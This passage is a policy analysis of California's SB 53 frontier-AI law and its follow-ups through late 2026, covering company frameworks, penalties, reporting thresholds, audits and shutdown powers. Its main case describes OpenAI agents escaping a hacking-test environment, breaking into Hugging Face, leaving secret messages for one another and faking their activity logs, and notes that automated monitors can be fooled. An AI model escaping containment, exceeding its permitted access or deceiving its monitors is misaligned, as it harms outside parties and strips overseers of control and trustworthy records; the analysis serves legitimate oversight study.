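| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework | C | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | Frameworks of 2025 and 2026 | C- | D+ | 1.32 |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework of August 2025 | D | F | 0.65 |

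The grades are informed opinions, and the panel leaned towards people who want stricter rules. Stuart Russell had signed the professors' letter for SB 1047, and Sneha Revanur founded Encode, a sponsor of both California bills. The Institute keeps each panelist's grades confidential, so readers cannot see how much the panelists disagreed.

For two of the five companies, the index also graded a document other than the framework SB 53 requires. It graded OpenAI's voluntary framework, which is more demanding than its legal one, and an xAI framework that predates the company's first legal one and still had numerical limits. The Institute's general finding, that the frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds, truly independent audits and clear decision-making authority, applies at least as well to the newer documents.

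### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the first model to reach the "high" level for cybersecurity in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI released it without safeguards that the framework required. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) described the case as a possible first test of SB 53.

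The argument was about safeguards against misalignment, meaning a model acting on its own against its developer's intentions, for instance by deceiving staff or sabotaging research. Two tables in the Preparedness Framework cover these safeguards.

- The first table lists what OpenAI must do at each danger level. For a model at the high level in cybersecurity, it requires safeguards against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment". A neighbouring column explains why such a model is dangerous, and mentions that it could get around OpenAI's controls "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability".
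- The second table concerns abilities that OpenAI is still studying. One is long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long plan, such as a cyberattack, without human direction. The potential response is to require a report on misalignment safeguards if the model is at the high level or above in any main category.

OpenAI said the wording was "ambiguous" but that it had meant the extra safeguards to apply only to a model with both high cyber ability and long-range autonomy. It had explained this in the safety report published with GPT-5.3-Codex. The model had shown no long-range autonomy in indirect tests, and internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, agreed. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied with SB 53.

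Nathan Calvin, by then general counsel of Encode, replied that the text did not look ambiguous to him. He thought OpenAI should have either changed its plan before the release or admitted that it had not followed it. The Midas Project added that OpenAI had no conclusive test for autonomy and that an earlier, less capable OpenAI model had already led international rankings for completing tasks on its own.

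The first table supports the critics. The words "in conjunction with" appear where OpenAI explains the risk, but the column that lists the required safeguards has no such condition. That column limits the requirement to large-scale internal use, so the Attorney General would have needed evidence of how widely OpenAI's own staff used the model, not just evidence that OpenAI had released it to customers.

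The second table fits OpenAI's reading better. Its entry describes a response to long-range autonomy, so applying it to a model without that ability would be odd. The heading "potential response" also makes the entry look less like a firm promise.

OpenAI could perhaps have avoided the dispute with little extra work. Under its framework, one argument that counts as protection against a misaligned model is that the model cannot carry out tasks autonomously. OpenAI made almost exactly that argument to explain why it needed no such protection. If it had presented the same evidence in a safeguards report before the release, critics could still have called the evidence weak, but they would have found it much harder to say that OpenAI had skipped a required step.

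The dispute over the wording matters because nobody can yet measure long-range autonomy reliably. If the requirement depends on autonomy, the state must prove something that OpenAI's own researchers cannot settle, but OpenAI has already supplied the proof if the requirement depends only on the cyber level. Courts often interpret an unclear contract against the party that wrote it. SB 53 contains no such rule for frameworks, although one would give developers a reason to write clearly.

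A spokesperson for the Attorney General told Nolan that the office was committed to enforcing the state's laws, including those on AI, but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The public could not tell whether the state had accepted OpenAI's reading, was preparing a case or had never examined the matter. Confidentiality is normal early in an investigation, but here it also left other developers without guidance on how literally they had to follow their own documents.

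Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the possible breach "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets is". OpenAI's new framework of May 2026 made a repeat less likely. Its second cyber tier keeps much of the wording of the old "high" level but drops the specific requirement for misalignment safeguards, so critics of a similar release could no longer cite that requirement in the legal document. The published documents do not show whether the February dispute influenced the change, and OpenAI also had European requirements to meet.

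### Why a binding promise can become a vaguer one

Before SB 53, a company that broke its safety policy risked only its reputation. Now a hospital choosing an AI supplier can rely more on the supplier's published promises, because the supplier may face a penalty for breaking them. AEI calls mandatory transparency the right starting point, both for this reason and because AI changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up.

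The same penalty makes precise promises riskier, which gives a company's lawyers a reason to prefer vague ones. Suppose they see a 20% chance that the company will want to skip a promised test during the year. Skipping it would risk embarrassment even if the promise were voluntary, but under SB 53 the company could also face a penalty, an investigation and a public lawsuit.

The companies' conduct in 2026 is consistent with this reasoning but does not prove it. OpenAI and Anthropic put their more ambitious promises in separate documents, and xAI removed the numbers from its framework. But xAI had first published those numbers in August 2025 and kept them in its first framework under SB 53, so the law did not immediately make it less specific. The European code calls for "clear and measurable thresholds", so it is unlikely to be why xAI removed the numbers, though companies may keep the details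 in texts that only regulators see.

Other companies could also learn from the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute to avoid specific commitments. OpenAI was accused of violating one of the more specific passages in its framework. A competitor with no comparable passage could have released the same model in the same way without being accused of breaking its word.

### The size of the penalty

The maximum penalty of $1 million per violation equals less than 18 hours of revenue for a company at the $500 million annual revenue floor, and about 26 minutes for a company with $20 billion in annual revenue.

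The cost of delay is a better comparison, because a company under pressure will usually be deciding whether to release now or finish the tests. Suppose a new model would raise revenue by a tenth, and a promised outside test would delay it by two weeks:

- For the company with $500 million, revenue lost = $500 million × 0.10 × 14/365, or about $1.9 million.
- For the company with $20 billion, revenue lost = $20 billion × 0.10 × 14/365, or about $77 million.

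If the larger company thinks it has a one-in-four chance of paying the maximum penalty, its expected penalty for skipping the test is $250,000. The revenue from the two weeks, $77 million, is about 300 times as much. That figure overstates the cost of waiting, since some customers would buy later and the company would save the expense of serving them. But if only a tenth of the revenue were truly lost, waiting would still cost more than seven times the maximum penalty.

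Even three maximum penalties for a single release would total only $3 million. The state would need to prove 77 violations for the penalties to match the larger company's lost revenue in the example. The fine can discourage a careless breach by a small developer, but a large developer that considered only the fine would release the model.

### Reputation, investors, employees and other lawsuits

Companies weigh their reputation as well as the fine. *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*, by the law firm Steptoe, warned clients that enforcement could also lose them goodwill among AI users. A court finding that a company had lied about catastrophic risk would probably harm it more than a $1 million fine. Reputational pressure is weaker when a framework is vague, because there is no clear breach to report, and weaker still if every major competitor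 also has a C grade.

Investors might help hold developers to what they publish, but their incentives are mixed. They have good reason to fear a catastrophe or a fraud case, and those who bought shares relying on false safety claims might sue. But they also profit from early releases, and may care more about next quarter's revenue than about a small chance of disaster several years away.

Employees can do more, because they know whether a test took place and are hard to replace. Mission Local reported that more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies had signed a letter calling for slower development. An Anthropic researcher resigned publicly over safety in 2026, after the company's lead safeguards researcher left in February. Such protests can hurt a company even when it has broken no rule, so employees are a useful check on promises that are too weak as well as on broken ones.

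Developers may face larger legal risks from other laws against deception than from SB 53. In *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, the Florida Attorney General's Office announced a suit accusing the company and Sam Altman of concealing serious risks of ChatGPT and suppressing internal warnings. The case is about harm to users, including children, and the accusations were unproven when the office announced them. But it shows that a state can challenge reassuring public statements without first finding a broken promise in a safety framework. A cautious developer might respond to this risk by improving safety or by making its statements less reassuring.

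In its June 2026 proposal for federal law, Anthropic (2026) wrote that transparency alone "is not sufficient for advanced AI", though it gives governments, evaluators and the public a record they can use.

### What outsiders can find out about compliance

Anyone can read the frameworks, compare one version with the next and check whether a company has published a report on a new model. Outsiders can also catch contradictions between documents, as the Midas Project tried to do. It could make its case because OpenAI had announced that the model had reached the high level. If a company tested a model poorly and reported that it was below the threshold, outsiders would have much less evidence to work with.

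Outsiders usually cannot see the tests or the discussions before a release. Incident reports do not fill this gap because they go to the state, and KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* stressed that telling the state is different from telling the public. The Future of Life Institute's survey could fill some gaps, but answering was voluntary, and xAI did not respond.

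It is unclear how many companies the law covers. Brookings estimated about five to eight, including Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, but also said that no existing model had reached the computing threshold. Those statements are hard to reconcile, because the law covers only companies that have begun to train a model above that threshold. Without the computing figures, an outsider may not know whether a company with a poor framework is breaking the law or doing more than it requires.

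Legislators had much the same difficulty. On 10 August 2026, seven months after the law took effect, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", according to Mission Local. Bauer-Kahan chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, which had handled the bill, and she was speaking at a hearing called after models at OpenAI had broken into another company's systems. The state's annual reports, which begin in 2027, do not have to cover whether companies are complying.

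## The OpenAI incident of July 2026 and the limits of mandatory reporting

In July 2026, OpenAI's models left their test environment during an internal test of hacking skill and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models and data. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July, and five days later OpenAI said its models had carried it out.

SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services, but the office did not think this event qualified. The law lists four kinds of incident, and an event qualifies if it fits any one of them.

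### Incidents that require injury or catastrophic damage

The first kind is unauthorised access to a model's weights that results in death or bodily injury. This doesn't cover the Hugging Face break-in, because the models broke into Hugging Face's servers rather than stealing OpenAI's weights. In a separate attack, OpenAI's agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, which the state filed that November. Even if those agents had copied the weights, this category would have required a report only if somebody had died or been injured as a result.

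The second kind is harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. The models' conduct matches two of the three types listed in the law, since they carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evaded their developer's control. However, the damage was far below the $1 billion threshold. The law also excludes any fall in the value of a company's equity, so a $2 billion drop in Hugging Face's valuation after the breach would not have counted.

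The third kind of incident involves loss of control. OpenAI did lose control of its models, but the law again requires death or bodily injury. The California Attorney General's Office says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. This category would not cover any of those cases without a physical injury.

### Deception and the exception for evaluations

The fourth kind covers a frontier model that uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. It requires no harm. This is the only kind that might fit the OpenAI incident, assuming OpenAI's models were large enough to count as frontier models.

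*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), a July analysis by two lawyers, went through the legal elements and found deception arguable. The models had got around OpenAI's restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen answers. But they might have just used every available means to solve the task, and nobody outside OpenAI yet knew whether they had tried to hide what they were doing.

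In late August, METR and Redwood Research, another AI research organisation, published more evidence in a report on the incident. According to Mission Local, they found that the agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their own activity logs. Developers use such logs to monitor their models, so faking them is a very clear example of a deceptive technique against monitoring. A lawyer could still dispute whether a model can act "to subvert" anything, since the phrase implies a purpose.

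The law excludes deception in an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". KQED reported that this expressly excluded the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but the exception is probably narrower than that. "This behavior" refers to deceiving the developer to get around its controls. If a developer plants a fake log to see whether a model will tamper with it, the exception applies, because the developer designed the test to produce tampering. If the developer asks a model to break into a practice target and the model tampers with the developer's real logs, the exception should not apply. Arnold and Llerena also thought that OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking on a specific task in a controlled environment, not to elicit deception.

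OpenAI had built the closed test environment to keep the models in, so it had not designed the test to make them attack its own controls. It could argue that some attempt was still to be expected, because a hacking test rewards models for getting around controls and it had switched off the filters that normally stop them from attacking systems.

The last element, a materially increased catastrophic risk, is harder to establish. Arnold and Llerena doubted that the event demonstrated one. They pointed out that most improvements in AI models make their actions more consequential, and a breach with limited financial harm and no physical injury falls far short of mass casualties.

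According to the Attorney General's complaint, hundreds of agents took part in an attack that lasted about two and a half days, and OpenAI said it found out only when Hugging Face told it. The agents were trying to get test answers, which limited the damage. If OpenAI could not see what they were doing, it could not have relied on stopping them from doing something more dangerous.

It is unclear how much a risk must rise to have "materially" increased. Suppose an analyst had estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that OpenAI's models would cause a catastrophe within a year, then raised the estimate to 1 in 1,000 after the event. The estimated risk would be ten times higher, which sounds material, but it would have risen by less than a tenth of a percentage point, which may not. It is also unclear whether a risk has "increased" if the models were just as dangerous before and the event only revealed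 the danger.

The case for reporting was therefore stronger than many accounts suggested, especially after the findings about the logs, though OpenAI could reasonably have concluded that it had no duty to report. Arnold and Llerena objected to making the duty depend on questions like these. Reports are supposed to give officials the information they need to judge whether a model deceived its developer or whether the public faces more danger.

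The state might not have learned much from a report anyway, because the law requires only a few basic facts, and OpenAI's public statement already covered most of them. Arnold and Llerena listed other facts officials would have needed, such as how hard the test environment was to escape, what instructions the models had, how long OpenAI took to notice and whether there had been earlier warnings.

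New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident exactly as California does, according to Arnold and Llerena, so an event that falls outside one of the three laws will generally fall outside them all.

### The hearing of 10 August

The Assembly's privacy committee held a hearing on the attack on 10 August. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, said that the event "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local, which did not report any further reasoning from him. If the office was relying on the lack of injuries, that rules out the first and third kinds of incident but not the fourth. If it was relying on the exception for evaluations, it was probably wrong. A judgement that catastrophic risk had not materially increased would be easier to defend, and officials would have made it before METR and Redwood Research published their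 findings.

OpenAI knew of the attack by 21 July at the latest, so any required report would have been due within 15 days, by 5 August. But if OpenAI learned only later that the agents had faked their logs, it could argue that it had not discovered a critical safety incident until then.

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee, said it was "no secret" that no frontier company had met the law's reporting thresholds when it passed. Thresholds set above anything that had yet happened are better suited to detecting disasters than to giving early warning, which the legislature also wanted. The legislature wrote in its findings that timely reports would help the government respond if dangerous abilities emerged.

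The office later defended the threshold. A spokesperson told Mission Local that the law was not meant to cover "every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company". The state doesn't need to review routine incidents such as phishing emails, and the Working Group had recommended starting with a narrow list. But in this case, an AI company's own models carried out the attack. A reporting category for models that break into outside systems without permission would exclude nearly all ordinary cybersecurity incidents. Even a short report on each of the 80 losses of control that OpenAI admitted would have been a manageable number for the state to review.

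The Working Group had also expected officials to widen the list as they learned more. SB 53 gives the office no power to do that, so only the legislature can add a category.

Soon afterwards, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, and Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May. OpenAI had not disclosed the hijacking. Mission Local reported that SB 53 did not cover these incidents either.

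### What OpenAI let the investigators examine

The public knows about the faked logs because OpenAI chose to give METR and Redwood Research access. SB 53 requires a large developer to describe how it uses outside assessors, but not to give them access after an incident, so OpenAI could set the terms of that access.

OpenAI limited the investigation to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although it acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far its security had failed, or how effectively it had investigated and fixed the problem. Nathan Calvin of Encode told Mission Local that the investigators had done a good job but had not discussed "OpenAI's organizational failures".

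The investigators could therefore learn a good deal about what the models had done, but much less about whether the company had been careless. A company may have sound reasons for some limits, such as keeping an unrepaired weakness secret or getting a report out quickly, but those reasons do not justify preventing outsiders from asking what the company did after the first warnings in May. Members of Congress also demanded records from OpenAI, with little success.

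### Whether SB 1047 would have covered the event

Scott Wiener, by then a candidate for Congress, told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the incident, "given the multiple state pathways to trigger the bill". This could mean that OpenAI would have had to report the attack or that the bill would have helped prevent it, and the first is much more likely. In July he had told KQED that he still considered SB 53 strong but did not regard the work as finished.

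SB 1047 defined four kinds of safety incident, and two seem to fit the OpenAI case. One was a model autonomously doing something other than what a user had requested. OpenAI had asked its models to hack, but not to hack Hugging Face. Another was a critical failure of technical or administrative controls. The test environment did not contain the models, and monitoring did not detect that they had left. The category for escaped weights fits poorly, because a model can attack an outside server without its weights leaving the developer's computers. The remaining category required unauthorized use of the model to cause or enable a critical harm.

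The table compares the definition in SB 1047 with the fourth kind of incident in SB 53.

| Question | SB 53 | SB 1047 |
|---|---|---|
| Must the model have deceived its developer? | Yes | No |
| Are some evaluations exempt? | Yes, if designed to elicit the deception | No |
| How much must the risk have increased? | Materially | Demonstrably, with no minimum |
| How much property damage makes the feared harm large enough? | More than $1 billion | At least $500 million |
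| How soon must the developer report? | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours |
| Who receives the report? | Office of Emergency Services | Attorney General |

Under SB 1047, OpenAI could still have argued that the event had not demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, or had only revealed an existing risk. But it would have had fewer arguments against reporting than under SB 53, and Wiener is probably right that SB 1047 would have required a report.

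A report might also have come earlier, since the 72-hour reporting period would have started once OpenAI had good reason to believe that an incident had occurred. If the irregular activity in May had already shown OpenAI's staff that agents were escaping, the state could have learned of the problem weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. The outside investigators did not examine what the staff saw in May.

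It is more doubtful that SB 1047 would have prevented the incident. Its ban on using a model that posed an unreasonable risk did not apply to "training or reasonable evaluation", and OpenAI was evaluating its models. The Attorney General could have argued that testing dangerous models in a weak environment was not reasonable. If that argument failed, the state would have had to rely on the duties that began before training, which had no exception for evaluations. Those duties included being able to shut a model down and taking reasonable care to keep it from posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

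A shutdown switch would probably not have helped, because Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack before OpenAI had connected the attack to its own test. The duty of care might have led OpenAI to build a stronger test environment or watch it more closely. But the duty concerned critical harms, so a company could have convinced a court that it had taken reasonable care against mass casualties while leaving a gap that let its models steal test answers.

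SB 1047's audits would probably have come too late. The bill required developers to hire an auditor each year from 1 January 2026, so a developer could have waited until after July to hire its first, and the state's binding audit rules were not due until 2027. Calvin was cautious, telling Mission Local that with SB 1047 "we could have started to work" on mandatory audits. A former OpenAI employee estimated that the bill would have sped up state AI policy by about two years, which is more plausible than a claim that it would have stopped this attack.

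The difference between the bills would have been larger after the incident. Under SB 1047, an auditor with a right to unredacted material would have had to assess OpenAI's safeguards and internal controls, which METR and Redwood Research had agreed not to examine. The Attorney General could also have demanded the full safety protocol and sued OpenAI for failing to take reasonable care.

### Replies from the governor's office and Congress

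Newsom's spokesperson, Tara Gallegos, rejected the criticism of the veto, telling Mission Local that its questions ignored the governor's signing of SB 53, which "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". However, the law's updating process requires the Department of Technology to advise each year on which models and developers the law covers, not on what counts as a critical safety incident.

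Lofgren and Khanna, two of the eight members of Congress who had asked Newsom for the veto, stood by their opposition. Khanna called for a federal AI Safety Institute to regulate reinforcement learning (training models by rewarding success), which he described as "the exact issue that caused" the incident. A federal regulator could cover developers in every state and would have better access to national security expertise. But Congress had created no such regulator in the two years since the veto, so Khanna's answer is a better argument for federal rules than for leaving California without its own.

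In their 2024 letter, the eight members called the bill's concerns hypothetical. The attack showed that at least one of those concerns, models acting outside their developer's control, was real. It did not show that mass casualties were close, so Wiener's claim that he and his allies had been right and the critics wrong somewhat overstates the evidence.

### The Attorney General's investigation and lawsuit

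Rob Bonta, California's Attorney General, did not need an incident report to investigate. He said his office had been involved since the start and was watching whether the industry complied with state laws, including those on consumer protection, data security and privacy, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarises reporting by Politico. He also had a 2025 agreement that cleared OpenAI's restructuring on condition that it made binding security commitments.

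At the end of September, California Attorney General Bonta's office served a subpoena, a legal demand for evidence, as part of a formal investigation into the attack (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). On 16 November, he announced a lawsuit against OpenAI. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reported that the lawsuit accuses the company of repeatedly obstructing the state's investigations.

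The California Attorney General's Office cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws on the title page of its complaint. A public nuisance is conduct that unreasonably interferes with the rights of the public at large. The state accuses OpenAI of misleading people about its safeguards and of testing models it knew to be dangerous in a "flawed and exploitable testing environment". It says that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had already escaped and were misusing other companies' resources. It also says OpenAI did not follow its own internal policies.

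These are allegations, and the case had just begun by early December 2026. If the state proves them, some of the conduct might also violate SB 53, which forbids developers from making misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk and requires large developers to comply with their own published frameworks. An event can reveal a breach of those duties even if the company does not have to report it.

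The lawsuit asks for remedies that SB 53 lacks, including an injunction that could require OpenAI to secure its test environment. SB 53's penalty of up to $1 million per violation would not require that. The state mainly argues that the attack was foreseeable and that OpenAI did too little to prevent it, which resembles a claim that the company failed to take reasonable care. Bonta is therefore asking a court to find in older, general laws some of the safety duties that the legislature left out of SB 53. The court may decline, since public nuisance law was not written for experimental software. Even if he wins, the standard would come from a single case decided after the harm, and other developers would have to work out how it applies to them.

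The dispute over evidence shows why Arnold and Llerena wanted officials to have investigative powers alongside a duty to report. According to the complaint, OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with some public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. Officials can use a subpoena to seek much more information than the short report that SB 53 requires, but a company can resist it for months.

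### OpenAI's request for stronger rules

On 21 August, a month after it disclosed the attack, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. In a post by its global affairs team, the company said the law should require developers to monitor new models during training and evaluation for serious incidents, such as breaking into computer systems. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, noted that the company had lobbied against the law a year earlier.

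The request addressed a weakness that a wider definition of reportable incidents would not fix. A developer can report only what it has discovered, so a company that does not monitor its models has little to report and may save money and trouble. A duty to monitor would remove that advantage, and it would be a substantive duty, unlike most of what SB 53 requires.

The value of a monitoring requirement would depend on what counts as monitoring. According to Johnson, METR has told Congress that many frontier companies rely mainly on other AI systems to watch the models they are testing, or on written instructions to the model about how to behave. If the law required only monitoring, a company could presumably comply by using an automated system that the tested model could fool. Legislators would have to be more specific, for instance by requiring that staff be able to detect within an hour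 that a model has connected to the internet, or that the model have no way to alter its own logs.

OpenAI's motives were probably mixed. The company had just suffered an embarrassing failure, and its new safeguards had taken up computing power and delayed its research. Rules that put similar burdens on rivals would reduce that disadvantage. Darren Kimura, the head of AI Squared, which specialises in AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the requirements could create a "moat" around established companies, because smaller developers would have to pay for staff, technology and review committees. OpenAI had made the same argument to Newsom in 2025, writing that large firms could absorb compliance costs while "early-stage teams often cannot". Kimura accepted that the protections might still be necessary.

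How much a monitoring duty would protect the largest companies from competition depends on whom it covers. If it applied only to large frontier developers, most start-ups would escape it, and the burden relative to revenue would be heaviest for companies just above the $500 million revenue threshold. Suppose adequate monitoring cost every company $20 million a year. That would be 4% of revenue for a company at the threshold and 0.1% for one with $20 billion. Legislators could narrow the gap by requiring the most expensive monitoring only once a company had a model capable of breaking into other companies' systems.

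## Audit laws, an executive order and new bills, September to December 2026

OpenAI asked California for stronger rules ten days before the legislature ended its 2026 session, which left almost no time to write a duty to monitor models. Two bills on outside checks were much further along, and Newsom signed both on 9 September. Over the next three months, state officials and legislators proposed restoring much of what he had vetoed in SB 1047, and in some respects going further.

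### Two laws about auditors

SB 813, by state senator Jerry McNerney, sets criteria for designating independent verification organisations, which can assess AI models for safety and risk. AB 1405, by Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, sets standards for AI auditors' independence, transparency and integrity, and requires the Government Operations Agency to open a registry of auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date only registered auditors may carry out a "covered AI audit", according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026).

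Both laws regulate the people who carry out verification. Neither appears to require developers to undergo it, since two months later the state was still recommending that verification become compulsory. Together, the laws resemble SB 1047's audit rules without the duty for developers to hire an auditor.

A voluntary scheme tends to attract the developers that need it least, because a company with poor tests can decline to take part while one with good tests gains a favourable report to show its customers. Buyers could change this by requiring a report, as a hospital group might before giving a model access to patient records, but most of the people at risk from a catastrophe are not the developer's customers.

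AB 1405's reach depends on its definition of a covered audit. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, an earlier version counted only audits required by another state statute. That would have left out frontier developers, because legislators had removed the audit requirement from SB 53 in 2025. The enacted definition covers any assessment of internal controls, processes or systems needed for compliance with state law. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their frameworks. An outsider who assesses whether a company's procedures ensure this is therefore probably carrying out a covered audit, even at the company's invitation, and would have to register from 2029.

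Registration could deter a small research group that knows one narrow risk better than anyone but has no staff for paperwork. But it gives the state some control over auditors who assess their clients too favourably. A 2025 version of the bill, which the California Senate analysed, would also have let the public report an auditor's misconduct on the agency's website. That provision is sensible because a developer is unlikely to complain that its auditor was too lenient.

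The 2025 version set a deadline of January 2027, two years earlier than the enacted one. A registry that opens in 2029 would have been in time for the audits removed from SB 53, which were to begin in 2030, but it would be late for a law that required audits in 2027 or 2028.

The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed both bills, saying they would create a separate Californian auditing regime while national and international standards were still developing. The worry is reasonable, since a company that needs a different audit for each of three states pays three times for much the same information. But these two laws add little to that cost until somebody requires an audit. OpenAI supported both bills and urged Congress to adopt "mandatory, capability-based" safety requirements, meaning rules that depend on what a model can do.

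### The order of 18 September

Nine days after signing the audit laws, Newsom issued Executive Order N-9-26. LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) linked the order to alarm over "rogue AI incidents". In it, Newsom told state agencies to speed up their work on SB 813 and AB 1405. He also convened experts to recommend changes to the state's safety laws, and asked them how companies and the state could shut down a dangerous model before it did more harm.

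The order therefore added no disclosure, verification or safety duty for developers. It resembled what the governor did after his 2024 veto, when he also asked academics for advice. This time the work took two months instead of nearly nine, and he assumed in his request that the state needed stronger laws.

The four experts were Jason Goldman, a former White House chief digital officer; Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University, who studies legal and regulatory systems for AI; Alondra Nelson, a former acting head of the White House science office; and Rob Reich, a Stanford professor who had advised the US AI Safety Institute.

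### The recommendations of 18 November

The Government Operations Agency published its report after consulting these experts and the Office of Emergency Services. As the Governor of California summarised it, the report recommends that:

- the state set baseline standards that all AI companies must follow;
- companies undergo independent testing and verification during training, development and deployment;
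- companies report more safety incidents than they do now;
- companies have verified protocols for containing their models and shutting them down, and the state be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency;
- the state have the power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

State standards would impose a substantive duty more definite than SB 1047's duty of reasonable care, which a court would have had to interpret. If a baseline standard set the biology threshold at "twice as well as with a search engine", imaginary developer A would know before release that its threshold of three times was unlawful, and the state would not have to prove carelessness.

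Somebody in the government must choose the number and keep it up to date, which is difficult. Anthropic found in February that its biology tests had lost most of their value as models improved. A standard for how a developer must test, who must repeat the test and how the developer must treat an unclear result would probably last longer than a fixed score.

The proposal that "all" companies follow the standards also goes well beyond SB 53 and SB 1047. It addresses Newsom's 2024 complaint that a law limited to the largest models would miss dangerous small ones. But a start-up with three employees cannot do what Google does, so legislators would have to vary the duties with the risk. The state would also need a quick way to identify risky small models.

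Independent testing is a verification duty. Checks during training would come earlier than the auditor's certificate that the June 2024 version of SB 1047 required. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, so a check made only at release would have come too late.

### When a state could order a shutdown

SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down, but the Attorney General would have needed a court order to force a shutdown. The proposal in the November report would let the state order one itself. LAist mentioned this power in its headline, *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026).

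Officials can use a shutdown power only if they learn of the danger in time. Under SB 53's 15-day reporting deadline, a shutdown order could come nearly two weeks after an attack like the one in July had ended. The power is therefore much more useful if the legislature also shortens the deadlines and requires developers to monitor their models. Even then, it would do little about stolen weights or a model that anyone can download.

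A mistaken order would also do damage, and the amount would depend on what the state stops. Suppose officials halt a training run that uses $5 million of computing power a day for three days. The halt costs only about $15 million, because developers save copies of a model during training and can resume from the latest one. If the halt removes a 2% chance of $1 billion in damage, it prevents $20 million of damage on average and is worth ordering. Shutting down a model that hospitals and banks use every hour could cost far more. Nobody will be able to estimate such a probability in an emergency, so the law would have to specify how much evidence is enough, who decides, and how soon a company can appeal.

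### Reactions to the report

Governor of California's *What they are saying* (2026) collects favourable comments, so it shows who the governor's allies were more than what people in general thought, though some of the comments are informative. Charlie Bullock of LawAI praised the guidance on shutdown powers and described the report as containing a ban on recursive self-improvement, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). The governor's summary mentions only the authority to cap it. A ban binds companies as soon as the law takes effect, while a power to cap has no effect until an official uses it.

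Reich said that there was "more oversight of the cafeteria" at a frontier developer than of its models. This is slightly unfair to SB 53, but a county health inspector may enter a kitchen, judge the food by the county's standard and close the kitchen that day, while SB 53 does not give any official any of those powers over a model.

Governor-elect Xavier Becerra said companies "do not get to grade their own safety" and promised to move quickly on legislation in January. His commitment matters more than Newsom's because Newsom will leave office before an ordinary bill can reach the governor.

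### Auditors inside the companies

The new legislature met on 7 December, and members introduced several AI bills the same day. One was AB 1, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), which lists the Secure AI Project and Encode, both sponsors of SB 53, as co-sponsors.

Washenko (2026), in *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*, reported that the bill would also extend the state's rules to more companies and to model development. Under the bill, state officials could stop a model's training in an emergency, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *California lawmakers introduce Assure Act to place auditors inside AI firms* (2026), which relays a Wall Street Journal report.

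Placing auditors inside a company goes further than SB 1047's yearly audit. If a developer skips a promised test in February, an auditor who arrives in December won't find out until the model has long been on sale. An auditor who works in the building can notice before the release. Federal meat inspection similarly keeps government inspectors on site whenever a slaughterhouse operates.

The meat inspectors, however, work for the government. An auditor whom the developer chooses and pays has a reason to please it, and one who works alongside the developer's staff for years may come to see the risks as they do. The state could reduce both problems by assigning the auditors, charging the developer for them and rotating them about every two years. It would also need rules against auditors taking jobs with the developer's rivals, since they would learn secrets that those rivals would pay for.

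Finding auditors may be just as hard. News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reported in October that California and dozens of countries wanted mandatory AI audits while lawmakers were still learning what evaluators do. Placing a team of eight at each of five companies would require forty people, all with skills that the companies are also hiring for.

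### Limits on self-improving AI

Senator Josh Becker and Attorney General Rob Bonta presented a different kind of bill, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act. Becker's *Senator Becker introduces first-of-its-kind AI pacing legislation to protect consumers* calls it "pacing legislation", and CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* uses the phrase "speed limits".

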